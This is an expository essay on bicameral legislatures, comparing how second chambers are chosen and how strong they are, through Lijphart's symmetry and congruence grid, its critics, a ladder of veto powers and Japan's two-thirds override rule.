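# Symmetric and Asymmetric Bicameralism: What Makes a Second Chamber Strong

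## What a second chamber is and when it is called strong

A bicameral legislature is a parliament in which two assemblies share the power to make law. In most countries, one assembly has seats in proportion to population, so a region with twice the people gets about twice the members. This is the population chamber, such as the British House of Commons or the US House of Representatives. The other assembly is the second chamber, which most countries call a senate and some call a council or an upper house. The Dutch call theirs the First Chamber.

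Second chambers existed before most of the arguments for them. Medieval parliaments brought together the legal orders of society (clergy, nobles, townsmen, sometimes free peasants), which sat in varying numbers of chambers. England had a single assembly until the fourteenth century, when the knights and townsmen began to meet apart from the great lords and bishops. France had three orders, and Sweden kept four separate chambers until 1866. Coakley (2014), in *The Strange Revival of Bicameralism*, treats the English split as a historical accident that later writers mistook for a philosophy of balanced government. The United States then gave the second chamber a different role. The Federalist Papers, essays of 1787–88 defending the proposed constitution, presented the states' equal votes in the Senate as a recognition of the sovereignty the states would keep.

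Second chambers now serve several purposes, and one chamber may serve more than one of them. Bulmer (2017), in *Bicameralism*, a primer for people who design constitutions, distinguishes chambers that revise the drafting of bills, represent territories, represent communities or occupations, or give voters a further check on the majority of the day. The Australian Senate represents the states equally, but because voters elect it directly, parties also use it to fight the government. The main objections to a second chamber are cost, duplication and deadlock. New Zealand, Denmark and Sweden abolished theirs between 1950 and 1969.

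### How a bill passes

A bill usually starts in one chamber, where members debate it, examine it in committee, amend it and vote. If it passes, the other chamber goes through much the same steps and then accepts, changes or rejects it. Once both chambers have accepted the same text, the bill goes to the head of state for signature. If the receiving chamber changes the text, the bill goes back to the chamber where it began.

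If the two chambers still disagree, the next step depends on the country. The bill may fail, a committee with members from both chambers may look for a compromise, or all the members may sit together and vote as one body. In many countries the population chamber can pass the bill again on its own, sometimes after a delay and sometimes only with a larger majority. Joint sittings generally favour the population chamber because it is larger. Coakley found that second chambers had on average 45% as many members as the population chamber. Constitutions also tend to give the second chamber less power over taxing and spending than over other laws.

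### How many there are

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the parliaments' world organisation, counts 189 national parliaments, of which 107 have one chamber and 82 have two.

Large countries and federations tend to have two chambers. Svoren's *Comparing Upper Chambers Across the World* lists the 25 electoral democracies that had more than 20 million people in 2024, and 20 of them had a second chamber. Peru, one of the five exceptions, returned to two chambers in July 2026, after 33 years with one, when 60 senators took their oaths, according to CNN Chile's *Vuelve el Congreso bicameral a Perú* (2026). Among the 69 democracies with fewer than ten million people, 50 had a single chamber. In Coakley's census of March 2014, 19 of 25 federations had two chambers, compared with 58 of 164 unitary states (states whose regions have no constitutional share of sovereignty).

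The trend over time is harder to establish. Published surveys put the two-chamber share at 59% in 1961 and 33% in 1996, but the early surveys covered only IPU members, which as late as 1975 included just 75 of 140 countries, so the size of the fall is uncertain. After 1996 the number of second chambers rose again. Coakley examined 25 of the newer ones and found that 24 were in unitary states. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classed 16 of the 25 countries as "not free". The rise in number is therefore poor evidence that second chambers have become more important.

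### Who sits in them

Voters directly elect the population chamber almost everywhere, but the way second chambers are chosen varies much more. Coakley classified 76 second chambers by their main selection method. Of these, 28 were directly elected, 28 were indirectly elected, and 20 were appointed or chosen in some other way.

Directly elected second chambers differ in whom their members represent. In ten of the 28, members represent the whole population, as they do in the other chamber. In 16, each territory elects the same number of members whatever its size. US states and full Swiss cantons elect two each (Swiss half-cantons elect one), Argentine provinces and Brazilian and Nigerian states elect three, and Australian states elect twelve.

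Indirect election usually means that regional or local assemblies choose the members. Dutch provincial councils vote with weights based on population, and India's state legislatures fill a chamber whose seats also largely follow population. More often, each territory gets the same number of seats. Coakley counted 17 indirectly elected chambers of this kind and 16 directly elected ones. Together they made up 33 of the 76 second chambers, and many were in countries that are not federations.

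Each of Germany's 16 state governments sends between three and six delegates to the Bundesrat, depending on population, and no one is elected to the chamber itself. Each delegation must cast its votes as a block. Coakley classifies the Bundesrat as indirectly elected but points out that the label is wrong. He also notes that it closely resembles the European Union's Council of Ministers, where national governments sit, although scholars usually call only the Bundesrat a second chamber.

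Appointment is the main method in Canada and several small Caribbean states. In Canada, the Governor General names senators on the prime minister's advice, and they serve until the age of 75. Hereditary seats are now rare. Most members of the British House of Lords held their seats by birth until a reform in 1999, which left 92 hereditary places. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* abolished those places on 29 April 2026. In Lesotho, principal chiefs made up two thirds of the Senate at the time of Coakley's census.

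A second chamber's power is related to how its members are chosen. Coakley gave his top grade for power to chambers that must consent to legislation and whose refusal the other chamber cannot override. This grade went to 46% of directly elected chambers, 14% of indirectly elected ones, and none of the rest. He calls the grading very tentative, and it covers only formal rules.

### Counting people and counting units

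An equal-unit chamber is a second chamber in which every state, canton or province has the same number of votes. A small invented federation illustrates the effect of this rule.

| State | Population | Seats in population chamber | Seats in equal-unit chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 million | 70 | 10 |
| B | 25 million | 25 | 10 |
| C | 5 million | 5 | 10 |

Suppose the members from each state vote together, though real members often do not. In the population chamber, A can pass anything without help. In the equal-unit chamber, B and C outvote A by 20 to 10, although they have only 30% of the population. Per head, C has 14 times as many votes in that chamber as A.

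If every bill needs a majority in both chambers, A must find one partner, and B and C cannot pass a bill without A. C, the smallest state, has no veto of its own, since A and B together hold 95 seats in one chamber and 20 in the other. But C gains a joint veto with B and some value as a partner.

### The dilemma attributed to Sieyès

The best-known objection to second chambers is attributed to the Abbé Sieyès, a clergyman and leading constitutional thinker of the French Revolution. It is that a second chamber is superfluous if it agrees with the first and mischievous if it disagrees.

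It is doubtful that Sieyès put it that way. Coakley writes only that the line is "attributed" to him, and takes it from a 1910 book by J. A. R. Marriott, published more than a century after the event. But Sieyès did oppose second chambers, at least for a time. According to *Sieyès versus Bicameralism* (Rubinelli 2019), he objected that a second chamber offended against equality, failed to limit power, and would drive the legislature into procedural impasses that opened the way to despotism. The last objection goes further than the epigram by giving a reason to fear deadlock, which is that somebody outside the legislature would profit from it.

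Scholars disagree about whether Sieyès came to accept conventional bicameralism. Coakley, relying on a 1987 study by Murray Forsyth, says in a note that he had done so by the mid-1790s. In Rubinelli's account, his 1795 plan still had a single legislature, alongside a separate body, the Tribunate, that could only propose laws. Rubinelli's account is more persuasive because it draws on the speeches themselves. It also provides a useful test of what counts as a chamber. Sieyès was happy for one assembly to debate in several committees in different rooms, provided that all the votes were counted together. By this test, a legislature has two chambers when each counts its votes separately and a bill must pass both.

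Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, had a variant based on whom the chamber represents. He held that a second chamber is useless if it represents the general interest and harmful if it represents a particular one. Both versions assume that the first chamber represents the general interest and judges it correctly. James Madison, defending the US Senate, assumed the opposite. He argued that a single assembly could give in to passion or corruption, and that requiring two distinct bodies to agree made it harder to betray the public. In a federation, a second chamber can also be defended on the ground that the units are parties to the union and have a claim to be heard as units. One can accept that argument and still suspect, as did Herman Finer, a political scientist whom Coakley quotes, that the makers of every second chamber wanted to defend something against everyone else.

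The dilemma also leaves out much of what second chambers do. A chamber that sends a bill back with amendments has neither approved it as it stood nor blocked it, and the population chamber may well prefer the amended text. The objection is strongest where voters choose both chambers in much the same way and no territory needs separate representation.

### Strength as an effect on law

Mueller, Vatter and Dick (2021), in *A new index of bicameralism*, observe that the influence of second chambers on policy ranges from negligible to decisive. Here, a second chamber is called strong to the extent that it can change what becomes law. It can defeat a bill, change its content, or deter a government from introducing a bill that the government expects to lose. Deterrence leaves little trace in the voting record, which makes strength hard to measure.

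A second chamber's formal powers can overstate its real power. If the population chamber in the three-state example can override the equal-unit chamber by a two-thirds vote, A can do so alone because it holds 70 of the 100 seats, so B and C have no effective veto. Raising the threshold to three quarters would restore their veto.

In real cases, too, a second chamber's influence depends on more than its formal powers. Algeria's second chamber must consent to legislation, yet parliament as a whole plays so little part in government that Coakley doubts whether either chamber is fully involved. Italy's two chambers have equal powers, but for some years the chamber that receives a bill second has often done little more than ratify the other's text. In 1975 the Australian Senate, where the opposition Liberals were dominant, blocked a money bill and so brought down Gough Whitlam's Labor government.

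A chamber can also use the same power more often at some times than at others. Under the Conservative governments of 1979 to 1997, the House of Lords, where Conservatives had long been dominant, defeated the government in 8% of whipped votes, those on which parties instruct their members how to vote. In the next two years, under Labour and before the 1999 reform, the figure was 25%. These rates indicate how willing the Lords were to disagree, but not how many laws changed as a result, because the Commons could reverse a defeat.

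Three terms help to explain such differences. Symmetry is how equal the two chambers' formal powers are; a system in which one chamber can overrule the other is asymmetric. Congruence is how alike the chambers are in composition. They are incongruent when they are chosen by such different methods that their majorities can differ. The political scientist Arend Lijphart based his classification of legislatures on symmetry and congruence. Mueller and colleagues add legitimacy, used here descriptively to mean that the public and politicians accept a chamber's right to use its powers.

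The founders of a global body for governing artificial intelligence would face the same choice between counting people and counting states. If the body counts people, a few populous states will lead it. If it counts states, governments that represent a tiny part of humanity can together veto what most people's governments want. A body that uses both counts must decide how strong to make the second.

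## Sorting second chambers by power and by composition

Most comparisons of second chambers start from a grid that Arend Lijphart drew up in the 1980s and later revised. *Patterns of Democracy* (Lijphart 2012) applies the revised version to 36 democracies from 1945 to 2010 to measure how far each country concentrates the power to make law. That power is most concentrated where one chamber decides alone, and least concentrated where two chambers with equal powers and very different members have to agree.

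Lijphart judges a second chamber's strength by its formal powers, how its members get their seats, and whether its composition favours some part of the population. Second chambers are also usually smaller than first chambers, their members often serve longer terms, and many renew their membership in stages, but the grid leaves these differences out. Lijphart grants that a small chamber can work more informally, but he does not think any of these differences makes a chamber strong.

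### Judging symmetry

Lijphart first compares the two chambers' legal powers, which in 2010 were formally equal in only five of his 36 democracies: Argentina, Italy, Switzerland, the United States and Uruguay. Elsewhere, the chamber based on population could often override the second chamber, and in most parliamentary systems the government answered only to the population-based chamber.

He then considers whether the second chamber has the standing to use its powers. In his view, a chamber that voters do not directly elect lacks democratic legitimacy and therefore real influence, while direct election can partly make up for limited powers. Two chambers are symmetric if their powers and standing are equal or only moderately unequal, and asymmetric if they are highly unequal.

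Four more countries count as symmetric on this basis. In Australia and Japan, voters directly elect both chambers. Provincial councils elect the Dutch second chamber, but it has an absolute veto, which no other body can override. The German Bundesrat is not directly elected and can veto only some laws, but Lijphart includes it because the state governments themselves sit there. He gives no formula for how much standing makes up for a given lack of power, so he draws the line between moderate and high inequality by judgment.

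### Judging congruence

Lijphart calls two chambers incongruent if they are elected by different methods or if the second chamber over-represents certain minorities. A second chamber that gives every territorial unit the same number of seats over-represents the smaller units wherever their populations differ, so it is incongruent whichever parties win the seats.

He measures this extra weight by the share of second-chamber seats held by the best-represented tenth of the population. In the invented federation, states A, B and C have 70, 25 and 5 million people and ten seats each. C has 5% of the people and ten of the 30 seats. The other 5% needed to make up a tenth live in B, where they are a fifth of the population and so account for two of its ten seats. The best-represented tenth therefore holds 12 of the 30 seats, or 40%. In the US Senate the figure is 39.7%.

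Lijphart also reports an index by the political scientists David Samuels and Richard Snyder. It adds up the gaps between each unit's share of the population and its share of the seats, then halves the total. In the invented federation, the gaps are about 37, 8 and 28 percentage points, so the index is 0.37, meaning 37% of the seats would have to move to another state to make the chamber proportional. The figures below date from around 2000.

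| Country | Seats held by the best-represented tenth | Malapportionment index | Lijphart's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 44.8% | 0.49 | Incongruent |
| United States | 39.7% | 0.36 | Incongruent |
| Switzerland | 38.4% | 0.34 | Incongruent |
| Canada | 33.4% | not available | Incongruent |
| Australia | 28.7% | 0.30 | Incongruent |
| Germany | 24.0% | 0.24 | Incongruent |
| Spain | 23.7% | 0.29 | Incongruent |
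| India | 15.4% | 0.07 | Incongruent |
| Austria | 11.9% | 0.03 | Congruent |
| Belgium | 10.8% | not available | Congruent |
| Netherlands | 10.0% | 0.00 | Congruent |

India's figures are closer to Austria's than to Germany's, but Lijphart still calls India's chambers incongruent because they are elected differently. State legislatures elect the second chamber by a proportional method, while seats in the first chamber go to the candidate with the most votes in each district.

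Lijphart counts the two Irish chambers as congruent, even though they are chosen in very different ways. Vocational and cultural interest groups nominate many of the candidates for the Senate, but the electors are national and local politicians who vote on party lines, and the senators they choose are mostly party politicians too. He also counts the chambers as congruent in four Caribbean countries where the prime minister nominates most of the second chamber, so that the same party has a majority in both.

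### The grid and the scores

The two judgments produce four combinations. The table shows where Lijphart placed countries as of 2010.

| | Incongruent | Congruent |
|---|---|---|
| **Symmetric** | Strong (4 points): Argentina, Australia, Germany, Switzerland, United States | Medium-strength (3 points): Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Uruguay |
| **Asymmetric** | Medium-strength (3 points): Canada, France, India, Spain | Weak (2 points): Austria, Bahamas, Barbados, Belgium, Ireland, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago |

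In effect, a country gets one point for a single chamber or two points for two chambers, plus another point if the two chambers are symmetric and another if they are incongruent. Lijphart considered putting weak second chambers in the same class as single chambers, but decided against it because even a weak second chamber divides power to some degree.

Lijphart used half-points for awkward cases. The United Kingdom and Botswana have asymmetric and incongruent chambers, but he lowered both to 2.5 because he regarded their second chambers as relics of a time before democracy. In the British case he pointed to the hereditary seats. Those seats have since been abolished, so by his reasoning the House of Lords might now deserve a 3, although it gained no new powers. Norway until 2009 and Iceland until 1991 scored 1.5 because voters elected one body of legislators, who then divided themselves into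 two chambers.

Some published scores are averages over the whole period, which can be misleading. Sweden's score of 1.7 puts it in Lijphart's weak class, but Sweden never had a weak second chamber in his sense. It had a symmetric and congruent one until 1970 and none afterwards.

Lijphart's labels have also changed. According to "The institutions of bicameralism" (Tsebelis and Money 1997), he called a system "strong" in *Democracies* (1984) if its chambers were both fairly symmetric and significantly different, and "weak" if they were either asymmetric or congruent. A second chamber strong on only one dimension was therefore classed as weak in 1984 but as medium-strength in 2012. Calling such a chamber weak in an older work does not necessarily contradict calling it medium-strength in a newer one.

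The meaning of congruence also seems to have changed. Tsebelis and Money report that in 1984 it meant similar political composition, regardless of how members were selected. In 2012, a different electoral method could be enough to make two chambers incongruent, as it was for India.

### Three countries in the grid

Switzerland scores 4 on Lijphart's scale because its two chambers are both symmetric and incongruent. They are symmetric because they have the same legislative powers and voters directly elect most or all of the members of both. The cantons' seats in the second chamber do not follow population, which makes the chambers incongruent. The United States gets the same score for the same reasons, although its Senate also approves treaties and senior appointments without the House. The scale has no grade for a second chamber with more power than the chamber whose seats follow population.

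Italy's two chambers are symmetric because they have equal powers over legislation, a government needs the confidence of both, and voters elect nearly all the senators. They are also congruent because they use similar electoral systems, and Italy scores 3. One remaining difference was the minimum voting age for the Senate, which Mueller and colleagues give as 25, but Italy lowered it to 18 in 2021.

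Canada also scores 3. The smaller provinces have far more senators per head than the larger ones, so the chambers are incongruent. They are also asymmetric, even though the constitution gives the Senate power. Bulmer lists it among the chambers that have an absolute veto on paper but seldom use it, because the public does not regard their members as having a democratic mandate. Spain is in the same cell for a different reason. Voters elect most Spanish senators, but the population chamber has the final say on legislation.

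Italy and Canada therefore get the same score with opposite characteristics. Whether they should is one of the main disputes about the grid.

### Legal powers and standing

The Dutch and Canadian second chambers both have an absolute veto on paper, and Bulmer gives the same reason for their restraint in using it. Yet Lijphart classifies the Dutch chambers as symmetric and the Canadian ones as asymmetric. The distinction is defensible because provincial councils at least elect the Dutch members, whereas Canada's prime minister picks the senators. But the word "asymmetric" alone does not show whether the constitution or public opinion is restraining a chamber. The difference matters to anyone designing a legislature, because granting a chamber a veto in the constitution does not ensure that the public will accept its use.

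Mueller and colleagues object that Lijphart's concept of symmetry obscures legitimacy. They favour scoring legitimacy separately, as does Meg Russell's *Rethinking Bicameral Strength* (2013). When Mueller and colleagues stopped counting legitimacy towards symmetry, they reclassified Germany as asymmetric and cut its score from 4 to 3. They left Canada at 3, but by the same logic they should probably have raised its score, since the Canadian Senate's veto would make the chambers symmetric if legitimacy were not counted.

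Lijphart set out to measure the power second chambers have in practice, not on paper. An index that rated Canada's Senate as equal to the American one would mislead most of its users. He was right to take a chamber's standing into account, but he could have reported it separately.

Treating symmetry as a yes-or-no matter also hides differences in second chambers' powers. Ganghof (2021), in *Beyond Presidentialism and Parliamentarism*, calls this approach a strong simplification. Japan and Germany get the same mark for symmetry as the United States, even though Japan's lower house can override the second chamber with a two-thirds majority and Germany's Bundesrat has an absolute veto only over certain types of law.

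Tsebelis and Money describe power by the procedure a country uses when its chambers disagree. This separates cases that Lijphart would class together. If the invented federation settles disagreements in a joint sitting, State A has 80 of the 130 votes and can pass any bill alone. If the bill must go back and forth until both chambers accept the same text, A needs the support of B or C. Classifying by procedure shows what the rules allow, though it does not measure standing either.

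### What counts as a difference

Mueller and colleagues also point out that Lijphart's congruence combines three things: the number of people each seat represents, the electoral method, and the parties in the chamber. As a result, countries can be classified by different criteria. India's chambers count as incongruent because of the electoral method, with little regard to which parties sit in them, while Ireland's count as congruent because of their parties, despite the unusual electoral method.

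Other scholars have had trouble applying the test. In the Czech Republic, voters elect the population chamber by proportional representation. They elect the second chamber in single-member districts, with a run-off between the top two candidates if nobody wins a majority. Taken literally, Lijphart's definition makes the chambers incongruent, so the country should score at least 3, but it scores 2 on the extended index that Mueller and colleagues use.

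One solution is to compare only the parties' strengths in the two chambers. *Bicameralism and government formation* (Giannetti, Pedrazzani and Pinto, 2020) follows Tsebelis and Money in calling chambers incongruent only if these strengths differ. On this view, a chamber that gives every state the same number of seats adds no separate veto player (an actor whose consent is needed to change the law) as long as its party make-up matches that of the chamber elected by population. Even if small states have many times their proportional share of seats, this has no effect when members vote with their parties and the parties are equally strong in both chambers.

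Ganghof uses a measure that also depends on parties. He lists every combination of parties that could form a majority in the population chamber, and calculates what share of them would also have a majority in the second chamber. Giannetti and colleagues supply an example that shows how this works:

| Party | Population chamber | Second chamber |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 26% |
| B | 25% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 20% |
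| D | 19% | 19% |
| E | none | 10% |

Apart from the coalition of all four parties, seven coalitions have a majority in the population chamber. Two of them, A with C and A with D, lack a majority in the second chamber. Congruence is therefore five out of seven, or about 71%.

A drawback of party measures is that they change with elections. By Ganghof's measure, congruence in Italy was very high until the early 1990s, fell after electoral reforms, and rose again after the electoral law changed following the failed constitutional referendum of 2016. Lijphart's classification of Italy stayed the same throughout. Predicting whether a bill will pass this year requires the party figures, but people drafting a constitution can settle only the seats and the electoral rules, and have to guess which parties will benefit.

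Even where chambers differ politically, the effect can be modest. Brown and Garlick (2023) examined more than 180,000 bills over ten years from 44 US states, all with symmetric chambers. They found only modest evidence that the second chamber to receive a bill passed it less often as the ideological distance between the chambers grew. But their figures cover only bills that had already passed one chamber, so they will understate the effect of disagreement if members do not bother to pass bills that the other chamber would reject.

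Vassallo and Tronconi, in *Unpacking the Second Chamber Incongruence*, think the concept of incongruence is misleading. They would classify the rules that produce it by how they affect the smallest coalitions that can govern. A coalition with a bare majority in the population chamber needs extra partners in the second chamber under some rules and can manage with fewer under others.

In the example above, A and C together have a majority in the population chamber but also need B, D or E in the second chamber, which is an enlarging effect. If a plurality system instead gave A 52% of the second chamber, A could pass bills there without C, which is a shrinking effect. Lijphart would call both pairs of chambers incongruent, but the first would hinder a governing party, while the second would help it deal with its partners.

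Australia looks like a case of enlargement. Its population chamber over-represents the two largest parties, while proportional representation helps small parties win seats in the Senate. A government with a comfortable majority in the population chamber therefore often has to look for votes in the Senate. The Czech and Polish arrangement, with proportional elections for the population chamber and single-member districts for the second, could have the opposite effect. Vassallo and Tronconi's distinction is more useful than a simple yes or no because it shows which way the second chamber pushes a government, but it still depends on predicting how people will vote under each set of rules.

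### Adding power and difference

Lijphart's scoring treats power and difference in composition as substitutes, so a country whose second chamber has only one of them can still score 3. But a second chamber with full powers may approve whatever the first chamber passes if the same majority controls both. A second chamber with a very different composition may have no more effect if the first chamber can override it at once.

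Multiplying symmetry by incongruence would reflect the idea that a strong chamber needs both. If each counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the product is 1 only for the countries in Lijphart's strong cell. Italy, Canada and Austria would all get 0. The 1984 labels were closer to this idea, because a chamber counted as weak if it lacked either quality.

Mueller and colleagues defend addition, and add their own legitimacy score to Lijphart's total. They report that multiplying by the legitimacy score instead of adding it makes little practical difference to the index. This finding does not settle whether Lijphart should have added his first two scores. Their explanation is closer to the case for multiplication, since they write that a second chamber needs to be incongruent to use its powers against the other chamber's wishes.

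Giannetti and colleagues have evidence that the effect of a second chamber's composition depends on its power. They studied 275 negotiations to form a government in 12 European countries after the Second World War. Differences in party strength between the chambers shortened the negotiations, but only where the second chamber had substantial power over policy. They argue that this is because parties wanting a majority in both chambers have fewer coalitions to choose from. The study covers how long governments take to form, not the content of laws, but its result is hard to reconcile with a scale that adds the same amount for difference whether or not the chamber has power.

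Tsebelis and Money argue that weak chambers can matter, because a chamber that can only delay a bill may win concessions if the population chamber is in a hurry. Two chambers led by the same party may still disagree. In the US Senate, for example, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes, so a party with a bare majority in each chamber can pass a bill in the House and fail to pass it in the Senate.

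These are good reasons not to give Italy and Canada a zero, but they do not show that power and difference in composition should count equally, or that each has its full effect without the other. The separate judgments of power and composition are more informative than the total, so it helps to check which cell a country is in when using Lijphart's scores.

### Power over the government

Lijphart's grid also omits the power to dismiss a government. He calls both the Italian and the Australian second chambers symmetric with their first chambers, but only the Italian Senate can remove a government by a vote of no confidence. Ganghof notes that Lijphart left this power out on purpose because he was interested in how chambers share legislative power.

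The omission affects one of Lijphart's conclusions. In 1984 he argued that a strong second chamber fits badly with parliamentary government, since rival parties could each control a chamber and claim a mandate. He thought the obvious remedy was a coalition large enough to control both. Ganghof and Sebastian Eppner reply that this depends on how far a second chamber restricts the choice of government, which they call its restrictiveness.

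Their simplest index adds a point if the second chamber can dismiss the government and another if it must approve a new one. It subtracts a point if someone can dissolve the chamber, because the threat of an election discourages obstruction. Italy scores 1 and Australia −1. A longer version also subtracts points for features that make it easier to find votes bill by bill, such as Australia's mix of electoral systems. On that version, Italy still scores 1, Japan and the Netherlands 0, and Australia and Germany −2.

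Ganghof and Eppner then examined 369 government formations between 1975 and 2018 in 28 democratic systems, including the Australian states. They compared each government that took office with the other party combinations that could have. Where the second chamber was most restrictive, a combination with a majority there had about 4.5 times the odds of forming the government, other things being equal. Where the second chamber was permissive, such a majority made no measurable difference.

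The estimate for the most restrictive chambers depends on only two countries, Italy and Belgium before its 1993 reform. In both, a majority in the population chamber nearly always came with a majority in the second chamber, so parties rarely had to choose. The result for permissive chambers draws on more systems and agrees with other research on Australia. It is good evidence that a second chamber can have a strong veto over laws without forcing parties into larger coalitions.

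Ganghof uses the term semi-parliamentary for systems that keep these two kinds of power apart. Voters directly elect both chambers but not the head of government, and only the population chamber can dismiss the cabinet. The second chamber has a veto that an ordinary majority in the population chamber cannot override. Australia, Japan and five Australian states meet these conditions.

Stephen Gardbaum's *Democratic Design and the Twin Contemporary Challenges of Fragmented and Unduly Concentrated Political Power* (2024) describes the core of semi-parliamentary government as "symmetrical" and "incongruent" bicameralism, and argues that countries with presidents could adopt it too. Unlike Ganghof's basic definition, Gardbaum's proposal requires the chambers to use different voting systems, so that the governing party is unlikely to control both. Japan is semi-parliamentary by Ganghof's definition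 but is a poor example of what Gardbaum recommends, because the Liberal Democrats held a majority in both chambers from 1956 to 1989, and Lijphart classes the chambers as congruent.

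## Formal powers from advice to absolute veto

Lijphart's grid gives each country a single mark for symmetry, but second chambers' powers vary widely. One way to order them is by what a government must do to pass a bill that the second chamber opposes. The government may only have to listen to the chamber's advice, or it may have to wait or win another vote, perhaps by a larger margin. If the chamber has an absolute veto, the government cannot pass the bill unless the chamber changes its position.

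| Power of the second chamber | What lets the bill pass anyway | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing more | Botswana's House of Chiefs |
| Fixed delay | Time | British House of Lords on money bills |
| Suspensive veto, simple majority | Time and a further vote in the population chamber | Irish Senate |
| Suspensive veto, supermajority | A two-thirds vote in the population chamber | Japan's House of Councillors |
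| Absolute veto on listed subjects | Nothing on those subjects; a further vote on others | German Bundesrat |
| Absolute veto on everything | Nothing | Swiss Council of States |

### How each power works

Botswana's House of Chiefs, now called the Ntlo ya Dikgosi, can advise the National Assembly, but the Assembly can ignore its advice. Lijphart counts it as a second chamber, whereas Bulmer describes it as an advisory assembly. It is not a chamber by the test drawn from Sieyès, because no bill needs its approval. Advice can still help a government that wants to find mistakes in a bill, but it gives opponents nothing to bargain with.

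A fixed delay expires automatically. In Britain, a money bill, which deals only with matters such as taxes, public spending and loans, can become law one month after it reaches the Lords, even if they don't agree to it and without another vote in the Commons.

A suspensive veto, which the other chamber can overcome, usually forces that chamber to consider the question again. If the Irish Senate rejects a bill or fails to pass it within 90 days, the population chamber has another 180 days to adopt it by a simple majority (more votes for than against). The government has to find time for the vote and win it. This is rarely difficult, because the prime minister appoints some of the senators, which Svoren notes helps the government win a majority in the Senate too.

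Some countries require an absolute majority to override the second chamber, which means more than half of all members of the first chamber, including those who are absent or abstain. The Czech Chamber of Deputies has 200 members, so overriding the Senate takes 101 votes even if only 180 deputies attend. A minority government that usually wins votes because some opponents stay away cannot override the Senate on its own.

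Spain combines the two rules. Its population chamber can override a Senate veto immediately by an absolute majority, or after two months by a simple majority. The Senate needs an absolute majority of its members to impose the veto. Because it also has two months to consider a bill before that, Bulmer puts the longest possible delay at four months. For urgent bills, the Senate has only 20 days.

When an override requires a two-thirds majority, a government can no longer wait for the objection to lapse, and even a party that won a comfortable election victory may have too few seats to override it. In Germany, on bills where the Bundesrat lacks an absolute veto, the Bundestag can override an objection with an absolute majority, unless two thirds of the Bundesrat objected, in which case it also needs two thirds.

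Some second chambers have an absolute veto only on listed subjects, and the government can override them on everything else. The lists tend to cover the constitution and the powers of territorial units. In South Africa, for example, a constitutional amendment that goes to the National Council of Provinces needs the support of six of the nine provinces, and the National Assembly cannot override a refusal. Britain's list is very short, but it includes any bill that would extend the life of a parliament, so a Commons majority cannot postpone its own election without the Lords' consent.

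In Switzerland the two chambers must agree on every law. If they still differ after several rounds, a joint committee proposes a compromise, and the bill fails if either chamber rejects that proposal.

### How common each power is

In *Elected Second Chambers and Their Powers* (2012), Russell used constitutions to determine how a government could overcome opposition from 52 second chambers that were wholly or mostly elected, directly or indirectly. She recorded each chamber's greatest power over ordinary government bills as of October 2011.

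| How the government can overcome opposition | Parliamentary systems | Presidential systems |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot | 6 | 16 |
| Joint sitting of both chambers | 4 | 5 |
| Supermajority in the population chamber | 2 | 5 |
| Absolute majority in the population chamber | 4 | 3 |
| Simple majority in the population chamber | 4 | 2 |
| No clear role for the second chamber | 1 | 0 |

Absolute vetoes were the largest group, but most were in presidential systems, where a government does not fall when it loses control of the legislature. Six were in parliamentary systems. Of these, Germany's veto covers only some bills, the Dutch chamber seldom uses its veto, and Russell had little information on Zimbabwe. That left Bosnia and Herzegovina, Italy and Switzerland as parliamentary systems where the veto clearly covered all ordinary laws and the chamber might actually use it. Some of the 52 constitutions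 have changed since 2011, so the table is a better guide to how common each rule is than to any one country's current law.

Joint sittings have no fixed place on the scale from advice to absolute veto, because the protection they give a second chamber depends on the chamber's size and the majority required. In India, the government can call a joint sitting if the second chamber rejects a bill or holds it for six months. A simple majority of those voting then decides, whereas Uruguay requires two thirds.

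Australia also settles deadlocks with a joint sitting, but the government must first risk losing office in an election. The Senate must twice reject a bill or fail to pass it in an acceptable form, with three months between its first refusal and the population chamber's second attempt. The prime minister can then have both chambers dissolved. If the new Senate still refuses the bill after the election, the two chambers can vote on it together. Australian governments had used this double dissolution seven times by 2016, according to Bulmer. Only one of the six that Russell counted led to a joint sitting.

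### Powers outside the ladder

Second chambers with the same veto can have different powers to change or introduce bills. The Dutch second chamber can reject a bill but not amend it. Russell observes that its members can threaten rejection, which may lead the government and the population chamber to change the text. In her survey, the Belgian Senate could amend bills but not reject them. The right to introduce bills is a separate power, and constitutions often deny it to second chambers when a bill involves spending.

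Limits on money bills vary in severity. The Irish Senate can hold a money bill for 21 days, compared with 90 for other bills. South Africa's second chamber has only the power of advice on money bills, because the population chamber alone decides whether to accept its proposed changes. Australia's Senate cannot amend a money bill but can refuse to pass it, which is a blunter and more dangerous power than amendment because a government cannot carry on for long without money.

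A second chamber's powers over appointments and treaties can differ from its powers over laws. Spain's Senate can only delay a law, yet it chooses four of the twelve judges on the Constitutional Court. A party that dominates the Senate may therefore affect how the court interprets laws that the Senate could not stop. Japan's second chamber has less power over treaties than over ordinary bills, because the population chamber's decision on a treaty prevails after 30 days without the two-thirds vote that a bill would require.

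Italy's second chamber can dismiss the government, but chambers without that power can still embarrass ministers. On 27 November 2026 the opposition in Japan's House of Councillors moved to censure the education minister, Yoshihiro Seki, over his fundraising parties, and lost by four votes. Even if the motion had passed, he would not have been legally required to resign.

Russell found committees that negotiate between chambers in 19 systems with elected second chambers, usually with equal numbers of members from each chamber. What happens if the talks fail matters most. In France, the government decides whether to call the committee and, if no agreement follows, whether to let the population chamber settle the matter alone, so members of that chamber have little reason to compromise. In Russia, the population chamber needs a two-thirds majority to proceed without the second chamber, so on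 paper its members have a much stronger reason to reach a deal.

### Japan's two-thirds rule

When overriding a second chamber requires a two-thirds vote, the chamber's power can amount to an absolute veto or a short delay, depending on how many seats the government holds, and Japan has had both within two years.

Japan's lower house, the House of Representatives, has 465 members, and its upper house, the House of Councillors, has 248. If the councillors reject a bill, the representatives can override them by passing it again with two thirds of those present, which is 310 votes when everyone attends. If the councillors do not vote within 60 days of receiving a bill, the representatives may treat it as rejected and override them in the same way.

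In October 2024 the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and its partner Komeito lost their majority in the House of Representatives, and in July 2025 they lost their majority in the House of Councillors. According to AP (2025), they won 47 seats in the July election and held another 75 that were not being contested, for a total of 122, three short of a majority. The coalition could no longer pass a bill through either chamber without help. If the councillors rejected a bill, it would fail unless parties outside the government helped supply the two thirds of the representatives needed to override them. Walters and Tsujihiro, in *More Political Uncertainty after Japan's House of Councillors Election*, expected the parties to assemble a separate coalition for each issue.

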